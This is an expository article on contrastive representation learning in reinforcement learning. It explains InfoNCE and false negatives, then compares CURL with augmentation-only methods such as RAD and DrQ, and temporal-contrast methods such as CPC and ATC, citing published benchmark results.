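# Contrastive representation learning in reinforcement learning and which states an agent treats as alike

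## What it means for an agent to treat two states as alike

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. An agent that works from a camera or a game screen rarely sees the same image twice, so it has to apply what it learns from one image to others that resemble it. Contrastive representation learning trains a neural network to capture that resemblance. The designer picks pairs of inputs that should count as alike, and training makes the network's internal descriptions of each pair more similar to each other and less similar to those of other inputs. In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced the loss function that most of this work uses and tested it on speech, images, text and RL in simulated 3D environments. In RL, the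 choice of pairs helps determine in which situations the agent will act the same way.

### The agent, its encoder and its heads

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone, whatever happened earlier. The agent acts by a policy, $\pi(a|s)$, which gives the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$. Its aim is a high return, the sum of rewards with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

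$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as the same reward now. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in $s$ and then follows $\pi$. A star marks the best achievable version of each, as in $\pi^*$, $V^*$ and $Q^*$.

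The agent receives an observation, such as a screen image, rather than the state itself. A single image may leave out part of the state, like the speed of a ball, so many agents use the last few frames together as input. Papers in the field often use "state" for both the observation and the underlying state.

A deep RL agent processes images in two stages, described in general form in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025). An encoder $\phi$ turns the observation $o$ into a vector $z = \phi(o)$, its embedding. Smaller networks, called heads, then compute action probabilities or a value from $z$ alone. In many agents, one encoder feeds both an actor head that picks actions and a critic head that estimates values. Sharing the encoder saves computation, but according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if the critic's loss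 dominates training, the shared embedding can become good for predicting returns but poor for improving the policy.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, gave the actor and the critic separate encoders and measured what information each encoder retained. On Procgen, a suite of games with randomly generated levels, the actor's embedding carried 20% less information about which training level the agent was in than a shared embedding did, while the critic's carried 35% more. So an agent can treat two states as alike when choosing actions but as different when estimating their value.

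### Why neighbours get the same treatment

Take the simplest head, a linear one, which computes a value as $v(z) = w \cdot z + b$. For any two embeddings,

$$|v(z) - v(z')| \le \|w\| \, \|z - z'\|.$$

If a linear value head has a weight vector $w$ of length 5 and the embeddings of two states lie 0.01 apart, their values differ by at most 0.05. The usual deeper heads satisfy the same kind of bound (Lipschitz continuity), generally with a larger constant. An update that changes the value of one state therefore tends to change the values of its neighbours too, including neighbours the agent has never visited. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro, 2021) proves that a deterministic policy over a discrete set of actions can be continuous on a connected state space only if it takes the same action everywhere. The probability of each action changes smoothly,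 but the most probable action switches at some boundary between embeddings.

Two states can be near each other under some measure of distance without being alike in a useful way. Le Lan and colleagues compare three such measures on a five-state MDP. If every state is far from every other, what the agent learns in one state doesn't help it in the others. If all distances are zero, the agent generalizes what it learns in one state to every state, but loses accuracy. The third measure falls between these extremes and groups states by their long-term dynamics. The optimal value function is still continuous under this measure, so nearby states have similar optimal values.

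When two states get the same embedding, the encoder aliases them, and no head, however large, can treat them differently. *Bad Habits* (2023), following a 1995 argument by McCallum, describes state abstraction and state aliasing as two aspects of the same thing. Both drop detail from the embedding, but abstraction drops detail that the task does not need, while aliasing in the bad sense drops detail that it does need. *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Machado and colleagues, 2021) gives a clear example, a game in which the agent must jump over a red obstacle but strike a green one. Randomising the colours and textures of images, a common training technique, teaches the encoder to ignore them. This helps a great deal in the original version of the game, where colour does not affect the correct action, but in the two-colour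 version it merges states that call for different actions, and performance on new levels suffers.

Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, worked out when aliasing is harmless. An embedding is $\pi^*$-sufficient if it merges two states only when the optimal policy is the same in both. It is $Q^*$-sufficient, a stricter condition, if it merges them only when every action has the same optimal value in both. A $\pi^*$-sufficient embedding can express the optimal policy, but an agent that learns from the embedding may never find that policy. $Q^*$-sufficiency guarantees that Q-learning, a standard algorithm for estimating $Q^*$ from experience, converges to $Q^*$.

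Two states can have the same optimal action but different action values, and experiments show that this difference can affect whether a network treats them as alike. In *A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs* (2019), recurrent networks that learned by adjusting action probabilities directly tended to merge two states with the same optimal action. In the runs that ended with a worse policy, the distance between the network's internal states for the two quickly fell to zero. A network that learned action values kept the states apart because their rewards differed.

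### The InfoNCE loss

Contrastive training shapes the embedding through comparisons. Each training example has an anchor $x$, a positive $y_1$ that should match it, and $N-1$ negatives $y_2, \dots, y_N$ that should not. A score $f(x,y)$, often the inner product of two embeddings, measures the match. The InfoNCE loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_N = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{f(x,y_1)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{f(x,y_j)}}\right].$$

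The fraction is the probability that a classifier with these scores would give to the positive. So the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy for the problem of finding the anchor's positive among $N$ candidates. Papers differ on the sign. *ViSA* (Nakamura, Yamanokuchi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robot learning, leaves out the minus sign and maximises the result.

The best possible score has a simple form. Suppose positives come from a distribution $p(y|x)$ and negatives from the overall distribution $p(y)$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that candidate $i$ is the positive is

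$$\frac{p(y_i|x)/p(y_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(y_j|x)/p(y_j)}.$$

Setting this equal to the classifier's probability gives

$$f^*(x,y) = \log \frac{p(y|x)}{p(y)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ can be any function of the anchor alone. It multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor and cancels. The scores therefore rank candidates for a single anchor, and without some further constraint a score of 3 for one anchor means nothing beside a score of 2 for another.

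$y$ counts as similar to $x$ to the extent that it appears as a positive for $x$ more often than it appears in general. The designer determines this by choosing how to draw the pairs. Reward, actions and the agent's goal affect the formula only if the choice of positives depends on them.

InfoNCE also has a reading in terms of mutual information, the amount that knowing $x$ reduces uncertainty about $y$:

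$$I(x;y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(y|x)}{p(y)}\right] \ge \log N - \mathcal{L}_N.$$

Van den Oord and colleagues used an approximation to derive the bound, and Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) proved it without one in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*. Minimising the loss thus raises a lower bound on the information that anchor and positive share. But the loss cannot go below zero, so the bound cannot exceed $\log N$. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) notes that the true value for natural images is likely larger.

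Adding candidates only partly fixes this. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, showed that when the true value is 2 bits, the estimate is at most about 1.19 bits with four candidates and 1.93 with 64. They then corrected the estimator by adding a class to the classification problem for the case in which no candidate is a positive. The estimates became much more accurate, but the learned representations did no better on later tasks. They conclude that contrastive learning works because it learns the ratio $p(y|x)/p(y)$, and that accurate estimates of mutual information contribute little to its success.

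In RL, maximising mutual information can also merge states that the agent needs to tell apart. Rakelly and colleagues constructed a four-state MDP with two actions, in which the agent gathers data by choosing actions at random. Under this policy, two of the states lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, so an encoder can merge them and still maximise the mutual information between the current and next embeddings. Yet the agent must take opposite actions in those two states to reach the reward. Planning on the merged embedding earned a return of 0.5, while the optimal return was 1.0. Including the agent's action along with the current embedding made the objective sufficient for every reward function, but the encoder then keeps anything predictable, whether or not the task needs it.

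### A worked example, and the trouble with negatives

Suppose an anchor has four candidates, and the positive scores 2 while each of the three negatives scores 0. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^0 = 1$, the positive gets probability $7.39/(7.39+3) = 0.71$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.71 = 0.34$. A uniform random guess would give the positive a probability of 0.25 and a loss of 1.39.

Suppose that one of the negatives shows the same situation as the anchor, recorded at another moment of play, and that the encoder has correctly given it a score of 2 as well. The positive's probability falls to $7.39/(7.39+7.39+2) = 0.44$ and the loss rises to 0.82. The loss has more than doubled even though the encoder is no worse than before. Such a candidate is usually called a false negative.

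The gradient lowers each negative's score in proportion to the probability that the classifier gives it, which is 0.44 for the twin and 0.06 for each of the other two. It pushes the twin's score down more than seven times as strongly as a genuine negative's because the encoder had correctly given the twin a high score. If the twin matched the positive pixel for pixel, no encoder could separate them, and the push lowering the twin's score would partly cancel the push raising the positive's. Real twins nearly always differ in something, perhaps a score counter or a passing cloud, and the encoder learns to use that difference to tell them apart.

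In *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) distinguish supervised training, where labels ensure that a negative is irrelevant to its anchor, from self-supervised training, where negatives come from the whole pool of data. An RL agent's experience has no such labels and often repeats, so a random negative may be a false negative, showing the same situation as the anchor. If the anchor's situation makes up 1% of the data, three random negatives will include at least one false negative about 3% of the time, and 127 will include at least one about 72% of the time.

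Using fewer negatives is not an obvious remedy. Li and colleagues proved that minimizing the contrastive loss gives the best possible ranking of relevant over irrelevant candidates. They also proved that, in the self-supervised case, the error from using only $m$ negatives shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. Large negative sets are therefore standard in image and language work. The image-and-text model CLIP, for example, used 32,768.

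How far training separates the twins depends on how the designer chooses positives. Suppose again that a situation makes up 1% of the data, and that the designer draws positives from anywhere within it. Each twin is then a hundred times as likely to be drawn as a positive for the anchor as to be drawn from the data overall. The optimal score is equally high for all of them, and frequent pulls together outweigh the occasional push apart. But if the only positive is an altered copy of the anchor itself, a twin from another moment has $p(y|x)$ at or near zero, so training lowers its score as far as the encoder allows. Twins then stay close mainly because they look alike and the encoder has limited power to separate them.

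### Within one environment, or across several

An environment here is a single MDP, such as one level of a game. Agarwal and colleagues consider a collection of MDPs that share their actions but have no states in common. They distinguish their contrastive method from earlier ones, which worked within a single MDP. One earlier method, CURL, matches two crops of the same observation, and they describe its aim as "state self-consistency". Others match observations to what follows them. Agarwal and colleagues' policy similarity embeddings instead match states across environments by optimal behaviour.

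The distinction between different states and different environments is less clear mathematically than it sounds. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang et al., 2021) describes a family of environments as a single decision process, called a contextual MDP. Its state has two parts, an ordinary one that changes from step to step and a context that stays fixed throughout an episode, such as the random seed that generates a level. Under this description, the family is one environment with a larger state.

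The context (here, the level) cannot change during an episode, so any positive drawn from the anchor's own observation or trajectory shares the anchor's context. However many levels the training data contain, these pairs can't be used to learn that a ledge in level 3 calls for the same jump as a ledge in level 40. Matching states across levels requires an additional rule, based on rewards, optimal actions, or the pattern of what happens after each state.

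An objective that works within one environment can still help across several. If altering the colours of an image trains the encoder to ignore wall colour, and two levels differ only in wall colour, the encoder will match their corresponding states even if no training pair links the levels. This works only to the extent that the alterations resemble the differences between levels. A moved obstacle or a new maze layout is harder to imitate by editing pixels. An alteration can also erase something the agent needs, as in the two-colour jumping game.

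### Two measures of success

Claims that a representation helps usually rest on one of two measurements. Sample efficiency is how much interaction the agent needs to reach a given score in its training environment. Zero-shot generalisation is how well it performs, without further learning, in environments it did not see in training. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced the Procgen benchmark in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, with a separate protocol for each measurement. For sample efficiency, they train and test agents on the full range of levels. For generalisation, they train agents on a limited set, 500 levels by default, and test them on the full range.

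An agent can do well in training and badly at test time. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, roughly as older Atari benchmarks do, and in most games the agents became competent over the first several levels. When the researchers shuffled the order at test time, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Agents trained on random levels still overfitted when the training set was small, and it took as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores.

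That gap is a common measure of generalisation, but it can be misleading on its own, since an agent that acts at random has a gap of zero. Kirk and colleagues recommend looking first at the test score and using the gap to break ties.

Garcin and colleagues proved an upper bound on the gap that grows with the information the actor's embedding carries about which training level the agent is in, and shrinks as the number of training levels rises. An encoder that treats corresponding states in different levels as alike should therefore generalise better, other things equal. But it usually cannot remove all information about the level. In their example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The most compact embedding that still allows optimal action has two values in every level, "accept" and "reject". But some levels have more defective parts than others,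 so "reject" comes up more often in those levels, and the embedding still carries some information about the level.

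## CURL and the matching of two crops of one observation

An agent that reads joint positions and speeds directly from a simulator usually needs far fewer steps to learn a task than an agent that sees only the screen. If the screen shows the same information, a good enough encoder should close most of that gap. *CURL* (Contrastive Unsupervised Representations for Reinforcement Learning; Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel, 2020) trained an encoder by matching each observation with an altered copy of itself, which is about the simplest choice of positives. Van den Oord and colleagues had already given an RL agent a contrastive loss. Unlike CURL, which predicts nothing about the future, their method involved predicting future embeddings, and it brought only marginal gains in a few environments.

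### One training step

The agent stores its experience in a replay buffer and draws a random batch from it for each update. On the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl), a set of simulated robot tasks, a batch has 512 observations, each a stack of three consecutive frames of 100 by 100 pixels. CURL takes two random crops of 84 by 84 pixels from each stack. One is the anchor, or "query", and the other is its positive, or "key". Each crop uses the same coordinates in all three frames, because otherwise a motionless object would seem to jump from frame to frame and the agent could no longer infer speeds from the stack.

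These crops change a frame only slightly. Each starts at most 16 pixels from the top and left edges, so every crop contains the frame's middle 68 by 68 pixels. Two crops of the same frame differ only in where those pixels sit and which strips of border surround them.

The query encoder turns the anchor into an embedding $q$ of 50 numbers. A second network of the same shape, the key encoder, turns the positive into an embedding $k$. The score of a pair is $q^\top W k$, where $W$ is a matrix that the agent learns along with the query encoder. The loss is InfoNCE, computed with this score.

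The anchor's own key is the positive, and the keys of the other 511 observations are the negatives. If the encoder does not distinguish the keys, all 512 get the same score and the loss is $\ln 512$, about 6.24.

Gradients from this loss change the query encoder and $W$ but leave the key encoder alone. Its weights $\theta_k$ instead drift toward the query encoder's weights $\theta_q$ after each update:

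$$\theta_k \leftarrow m\,\theta_k + (1-m)\,\theta_q.$$

With $m = 0.95$, the value for DMControl, an old set of weights loses half its influence in about 14 updates. The keys change more slowly than the queries, which gives the query encoder a steadier target. CURL takes this slow update from MoCo, a contrastive method for images. MoCo also stores some 65,000 past keys to use as negatives. CURL doesn't, because an agent limited to 100,000 steps has few images.

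The anchor crops also go to the RL algorithm. On DMControl, the algorithm is soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method for continuous actions, and its critic loss and the contrastive loss both update the query encoder, with equal weight. On Atari, the algorithm is Efficient Rainbow, a version of Q-learning tuned for small amounts of data. Srinivas and colleagues kept the equal weights in 22 of the 26 Atari games and cut the contrastive weight to 0.05 in the other four.

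### What the loss makes alike

In CURL, the only positives for an observation are crops of the same observation. Two views of one moment, shifted by up to 16 pixels, should therefore score high, and any other moment should score low. This objective relies only on self-consistency, and the designer contributes only the judgement that shifting the picture does not change the situation.

CURL treats every other observation in the batch as a negative. Some of these are false negatives, such as a walking robot's nearly identical pose one stride later, which calls for the same action. Consecutive moments are also treated as negatives, a problem that is worst early in training, when the buffer is small. With 1,000 observations in the buffer, a random batch of 512 includes, on average, about two draws from the four observations nearest to the anchor in time. With 25,000, the average falls to about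 0.08.

This crude rule probably helps because the scenery in these tasks changes little, and moments differ mostly in the robot's pose and speed. To pick out one stack among 512, wherever the crop falls, an encoder has to record roughly the information the controller needs. This argument fails if something irrelevant also changes from moment to moment, such as a video playing in the background. The encoder could then identify moments by the video, and cropping would do little to prevent that. The alteration itself can also do harm, as in the two-colour jumping game.

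### Scores on DMControl and Atari

To measure sample efficiency, Srinivas and colleagues ran CURL on 16 DMControl tasks and compared it with SAC trained on the simulator's state. On six of these tasks, they also compared it with earlier agents that learn from pixels, using ten random seeds for CURL. Scores on these tasks run up to 1,000.

After 100,000 simulator steps, CURL's median score over the six tasks was 560, compared with 296 for Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains or plans with it. The 1.9-fold gain that the paper reports comes from these six tasks, not the 16. By 500,000 steps Dreamer had closed most of the gap, with a median of 795 to CURL's 914.

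CURL was well behind state-based SAC early in training but came very close to it later. The state-based agent had a median score of 779 at 100,000 steps and 923 at 500,000. Among the six tasks, the gap at 500,000 steps was largest in cheetah-run, where a two-legged robot has to run fast. CURL scored 518 there, against 795 for the state-based agent, and three of the earlier pixel-based agents also beat CURL.

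On Atari, agents trained for 100,000 decisions per game, roughly two hours of play. Performance is usually measured by a human-normalised score, with a random player at 0% and a human at 100%. Over 26 games, CURL had a median of 17.5%, against 16.1% for Efficient Rainbow and 14.4% for SimPLe, an agent that learns a model of the game and trains inside it. But SimPLe had the highest mean, at 44.3%, against 38.1% for CURL and 28.5% for Efficient Rainbow.

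Crazy Climber alone accounts for that reversal. SimPLe scored about 207% in that game and CURL about 5%, which adds 7.7 points to the difference in means, more than the 6.2-point gap.

The median gain over Efficient Rainbow is the cleaner comparison, because CURL was built on that agent with the same settings. But the gain is only 1.4 points, and scores vary widely between runs, from 255 to 2,869 across CURL's 20 runs of Frostbite. Srinivas and colleagues count 19 games in which CURL improved on Efficient Rainbow, though the printed averages show 18. The number of games improved is more persuasive than the median gain, but the Atari evidence is much weaker than that from DMControl.

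### Taking CURL apart

The paper's appendix reports several experiments that each remove one part of the method. In the first, the contrastive loss compared single frames instead of stacks of frames. Scores fell in most environments, as one would expect if the full version learns something about motion. The exceptions were reacher, where an arm has to touch a target, and ball-in-cup.

A second experiment tested self-consistency almost on its own. Srinivas and colleagues blocked the critic's gradients from reaching the encoder's convolutional layers, so only the contrastive loss trained those layers, while the later layers still learned from reward. In many environments the agent did nearly as well as before, though cheetah-run was again a clear exception. So convolutional features trained without reward were often good enough to learn the task from. However, the images came from an agent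 that was learning from reward, and a different way of gathering data might have given worse features.

The CURL paper also examines why some tasks stayed hard. A network trained to predict the simulator's state from three frames had low error on tasks where CURL kept pace with the state-based agent, higher error on cheetah-run and walker-walk, and the highest error on tasks such as humanoid, where no pixel-based method of the time made progress. The frames may lack some of the state information, in which case no choice of positives would supply it.

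In the standard version of CURL, both the contrastive loss and SAC receive cropped images. In the experiment that matters most for later work, Srinivas and colleagues gave the crops only to the contrastive loss and left SAC with the original images. After 500,000 steps, this version still scored about twice as high on average as plain SAC from pixels (the median gain was 1.7-fold), which shows that the contrastive loss can help by itself. Giving SAC the crops as well raised scores further in most environments. The experiment doesn't show what the loss adds once SAC has the crops, because that would also require testing an agent with the crops and no contrastive loss.

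### The same crops without the loss

Two papers introduced that agent in the same month. Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020), including Srinivas and Abbeel, presented RAD in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*. RAD alters the images in each batch and then trains an ordinary RL algorithm on them. *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021) describes CURL as SAC with RAD-style augmentation and an auxiliary loss.

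RAD did better than CURL on all six tasks. Its median score was 827 to CURL's 560 at 100,000 steps, and 933 to 914 at 500,000 steps, where there was less room to improve. The comparison is imperfect because RAD used a different alteration on five of the six tasks. It placed the whole image at a random position inside a slightly larger black frame, so nothing was cut off. Laskin and colleagues had separated two effects of cropping, hiding the border and moving the picture, and found that nearly all the benefit came from the movement. In some cases a frame only two pixels larger than the image was enough.

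Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, also used random crops, but to reduce overfitting. They trained SAC from pixels with encoders of 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters, and the larger encoders did worse. Then they padded each image by four pixels on every side and cropped it back to its original size at a random position, which shifts the picture by up to four pixels. With these shifts, encoders of all sizes performed about equally well.

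Their method, DrQ, also states what a harmless alteration is. A transformation $f$ with random parameters $\nu$ is harmless if it preserves action values:

$$Q(s,a) = Q(f(s,\nu),a) \quad \text{for all } s, a, \nu.$$

If that holds, the agent can average its value estimates over several shifted copies of the next state $s'$ when it computes a training target:

$$y = r + \gamma\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q\big(f(s',\nu_k),a'_k\big).$$

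DrQ computes the target $y$ from two altered copies of the next state and uses that same target for two altered copies of the current state. With one copy of each, it is the same as RAD except for the choice of alteration and settings. At 100,000 steps, DrQ's median score over the six tasks was 686, compared with 555 for CURL, based on results that Kostrikov and colleagues got from CURL's developers. DrQ also had a higher median than CURL on the Atari benchmark, but the two methods used different base agents.

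CURL, RAD and DrQ all train for consistency across augmented versions of one observation. CURL applies it to the embedding and adds negatives, so it pushes apart the embeddings of two moments even when they have the same value and best action. RAD and DrQ apply it to the value by giving different shifts of one observation the same or a similar target. They use no negatives, so the encoder can map two moments with the same value and best action to the same embedding.

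Laskin and colleagues explained RAD's lead more simply: RAD optimises only the reward, while CURL also optimises a contrastive loss. Like Srinivas and colleagues, they defended the contrastive loss because it needs no reward. It can therefore train an encoder where rewards are rare or the task is not yet known, and it could serve as a pre-training objective. That is a fair point, but CURL's main results come from tasks where reward was available throughout.

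Laskin and colleagues also tested RAD's zero-shot generalisation on Procgen, with mixed results. In BigFish, with 200 training levels, random crops raised the test score from 4.3 to 6.7, while random recolouring of the image lowered it to 1.2. In Jumper, where the map layout changes, no alteration helped at 200 levels. In a version of the game CoinRun with unseen visual themes, recolouring helped more than cropping, as one would expect when the new levels differ in appearance.

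### Nineteen losses against augmentation alone

The RAD and DrQ papers left open whether another self-supervised loss would add more than CURL's. In *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2022) kept CURL's training set-up and swapped in other losses, for 19 variants in all. Some pull two views together without negatives. Others reconstruct the image, classify its rotation, or predict the reward, the action or the next embedding.

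Li and colleagues ran every agent on the six DMControl tasks for 100,000 steps with ten seeds. The table gives a selection of the scores, each an average over the middle half of the runs. The last column gives a relative score, which adds up, over the six tasks, how many standard deviations the agent was from the average of all agents.

| Agent | Ball in cup | Cartpole | Cheetah | Finger | Reacher | Walker | Relative score |
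|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no augmentation | 71 | 225 | 121 | 239 | 205 | 100 | −8.9 |
| SAC, crops from 88 pixels | 511 | 714 | 355 | 771 | 348 | 192 | 0.2 |
| SAC, crops from 100 pixels | 541 | 563 | 172 | 725 | 654 | 422 | 1.0 |
| CURL, crops from 100 pixels | 730 | 472 | 215 | 718 | 570 | 443 | 1.1 |
| DINO (no negatives) | 917 | 686 | 198 | 923 | 686 | 415 | 4.0 |
| RAD | 880 | 786 | 388 | 910 | 509 | 522 | 5.3 |
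| Best evolved combination | 851 | 613 | 314 | 915 | 625 | 697 | 5.5 |
| DrQ | 915 | 692 | 360 | 936 | 714 | 524 | 6.0 |

The third and fourth rows give the comparison that was missing in 2020. Both agents use the same crops, but only CURL has the contrastive loss. CURL scores higher on three tasks and lower on three, with standard deviations that often exceed 100 points. The loss makes no clear difference, but changing the crop does. Cropping from an 88-pixel image instead of a 100-pixel one doubled SAC's score on cheetah-run and nearly halved its score on reacher.

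Of the 19 variants, 11 did worse than SAC with the same crops and no extra loss, and a few did worse than SAC with no augmentation. The best single loss, DINO, did worse than RAD and DrQ.

Li and colleagues then used a search algorithm to choose the weights of several losses and the strength of the augmentation. The algorithm trained agents with many settings and moved toward the ones that scored well. The first search, on cheetah-run alone, gave CURL's loss a weight of exactly zero. The two later searches gave it a weight of 0.005 or less, while the largest weight in each was above 1. The best combination came from a search over all six tasks, so it had the advantage of being tuned on the same tasks it was tested on. It finished slightly ahead of RAD and behind DrQ.

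These results fit with the earlier finding that the contrastive loss doubled SAC's scores when SAC received only uncropped images. Training SAC on cropped images and adding the contrastive loss both teach the encoder that a shifted image shows the same situation. An agent that has learned this from its value targets gains little from learning it again through the embedding. On DMControl, the augmentation seems to account for most of the improvement, and the contrastive loss is one of two ways to use it.

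The results on Atari were different. On seven games, with 20 seeds each, Efficient Rainbow had a relative score of 2.1 with neither augmentation nor an extra loss. Training it on augmented images lowered that to −2.2, and CURL scored −0.5. Only an agent that also learned to reconstruct its images beat the baseline, with 4.8. DrQ's good Atari result does not really contradict these findings, because Li and colleagues used CURL's augmentations and a different base agent.

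They also tested the methods on a real robot arm, which had to move its suction cup close to a cube as fast as possible. Two cameras supplied the images, and the arm reset the task by picking up the cube and dropping it somewhere new. The agent failed to learn without augmentation. SAC with plain 100-pixel crops did best, ahead of CURL, the evolved combination and DrQ.

The negative conclusion concerns joint training, in which the extra loss and the RL loss shape the encoder at the same time. It provides little evidence about an encoder trained beforehand. Li and colleagues tried only two RL algorithms and concentrated on crops and shifts. They kept CURL's equal weighting for the single losses, although one of their tests suggested that a lower learning rate for the extra loss might help. They measured sample efficiency, so an encoder that gained nothing in its training environment might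 still have done better in a new one.

### After the dispute

In their 2025 survey, Echchahed and Castro trace augmentation methods from DrQ to DrQ-v2, which changed the base algorithm and refined the shifts, and then to SADA (2024), which allowed a wider range of augmentations without destabilising training. They describe CURL as a popular approach but note that contrastive methods need large batches and do not use reward, which is a disadvantage when reward is available. Another family of methods drops the negative examples and uses other techniques to keep all embeddings from collapsing to a single point.

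Contrastive losses were still in use in 2025, though often with different positives. TACO, one of the newer methods in the survey, matches the current observation and a sequence of actions with the observation that follows, so which states the agent treats as alike depends partly on what happens next.

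## Temporal contrast, which matches observations close in time

In CURL, the anchor and its positive show the same moment, so the loss carries no information about which moments follow which. Temporal contrast takes the positive from a few steps after the anchor in the same trajectory. The encoder then has to record whatever in the present observation helps to identify the later one, which requires more than recognising a shifted copy of the same image.

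The best InfoNCE score now depends on how much more often the later observation follows the anchor than it appears in general. Two anchors that lead to the same later observations with the same probabilities therefore have the same best scores, up to a constant that does not affect the loss. An encoder used only for anchors could give them the same embedding without increasing the loss, however different they look. But the encoder, or a slowly updated copy of it, usually embeds the positives as well, so it must also separate observations that tend to follow different earlier ones. Temporal contrast therefore lets the encoder merge two observations when they have the same futures and the same pasts, which depend on both the environment and the policy that gathered the data.

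The idea comes from Contrastive Predictive Coding (CPC), the method for which van den Oord and colleagues devised InfoNCE. An encoder embeds each observation, a recurrent network summarises the embeddings so far in a context vector $c_t$, and a separate matrix $W_k$ for each time gap scores the match between $c_t$ and the embedding $k$ steps later. Neighbouring moments share much local detail, and van den Oord and colleagues hoped that moments further apart would share only "slow features", such as the phoneme being spoken or the object in view. On speech, with steps of 10 milliseconds, a simple classifier using CPC's features recognised 28.5% of phonemes when CPC had predicted up to 2 steps ahead, 64.6% with 12 steps and 63.8% with 16.

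Van den Oord and colleagues added the contrastive loss to a standard RL agent, with predictions up to 30 steps ahead. They tested it on five tasks from DeepMind Lab, a set of first-person 3D mazes and games. After a billion frames, the agent did significantly better with the loss on four tasks. The loss made no difference on the fifth, a game of laser tag, perhaps because that task needs no memory.

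### Augmented Temporal Contrast

CPC was added to an agent whose encoder also learned from reward. Stooke, Lee and colleagues asked whether a temporal loss could train the encoder without reward in *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their method, Augmented Temporal Contrast (ATC), drops CPC's recurrent network and uses the random shifts and slowly updated key encoder from the work on single observations.

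A training step begins with an anchor $o_t$ and the observation $o_{t+k}$ from the same trajectory. The gap $k$ is one agent step on DMControl and three on Atari and DMLab. Three steps on Atari span 12 game frames, about a fifth of a second. ATC shifts images by up to four pixels. It shifts every image on DMControl and DMLab but only one in ten on Atari, where constant shifting hurt performance on Gravitar.

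The anchor then passes through three networks. A convolutional encoder turns it into a small stack of feature maps, a linear layer compresses those maps to a code $c_t$ of 128 or 256 numbers, and a predictor $h$ moves the code forward in time:

$$p_t = c_t + h(c_t).$$

Only the predictor's output has to match the later code, so the codes of successive moments can differ and the anchor's code can keep information about motion.

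Slow copies of the encoder and the compressor turn the positive into a target code $\bar c_{t+k}$. After each update, these copies move 1% of the way toward the current weights, so the influence of old weights halves in about 69 updates, compared with 14 for CURL on DMControl. The score is $p_t^\top W \bar c_{t+k}$, and the negatives come from the rest of the batch, as in CURL.

The RL agent uses only the convolutional encoder. The agent's later layers learn from reward, but no gradient from the RL loss reaches the encoder. When a similar separation was tried with CURL, performance on cheetah-run got worse. ATC's loss uses neither rewards nor actions.

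### Results without a reward gradient

The reference agent in these experiments trained its encoder with the RL loss, as is standard, and on DMControl it also used random-shift augmentation. This makes the comparison harder for ATC than CURL's main comparisons were for CURL, because augmentation alone can't explain ATC matching the reference agent.

On six DMControl tasks, with ten seeds each, ATC's detached encoder did about as well as the reference or better. It learned much faster on a version of cartpole that gives a reward only when the pole is upright. Cheetah-run again needed a different setting, here twice as many encoder updates.

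On DMLab, the laser-tag agent that learned from reward alone stayed at an average score of zero in the larger arena because it almost never tagged anyone. ATC could learn to represent opponents from the many frames in which they appeared, and its agent improved. In the maze task, where the goal object is rarely in view, ATC did slightly worse than the reference until Stooke and colleagues sampled trajectories with larger rewards more often. It then did better than the reference, but the encoder's training was no longer strictly free of reward, because reward affected which data was sampled, though not the loss.

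Results were weaker on Atari, where the detached encoder matched end-to-end RL in five of eight games but fell well behind in Breakout and Space Invaders. Using ATC alongside the RL loss, or only to set the encoder's initial weights, helped significantly in six of the eight.

Stooke and colleagues also pretrained encoders, froze them, and trained a new RL agent on top. The pretraining data, which they call expert demonstrations, came from agents still in training. For DMControl, the data were an agent's first 50,000 transitions, 5,000 of them random, and the agent had reached only 514 of a possible 1,000 on walker. This experiment has the most direct test of the time gap, because one of the comparison encoders used CURL's loss, with the same observation as anchor and positive. ATC matched or beat both that encoder and one trained to reconstruct a slightly later image on all four DMControl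 tasks. Only ATC kept up with the end-to-end agent on all four. It also beat CPC at laser tag, and it did better than the end-to-end agent in three of four Atari games. Many of these comparisons rest on three or four seeds.

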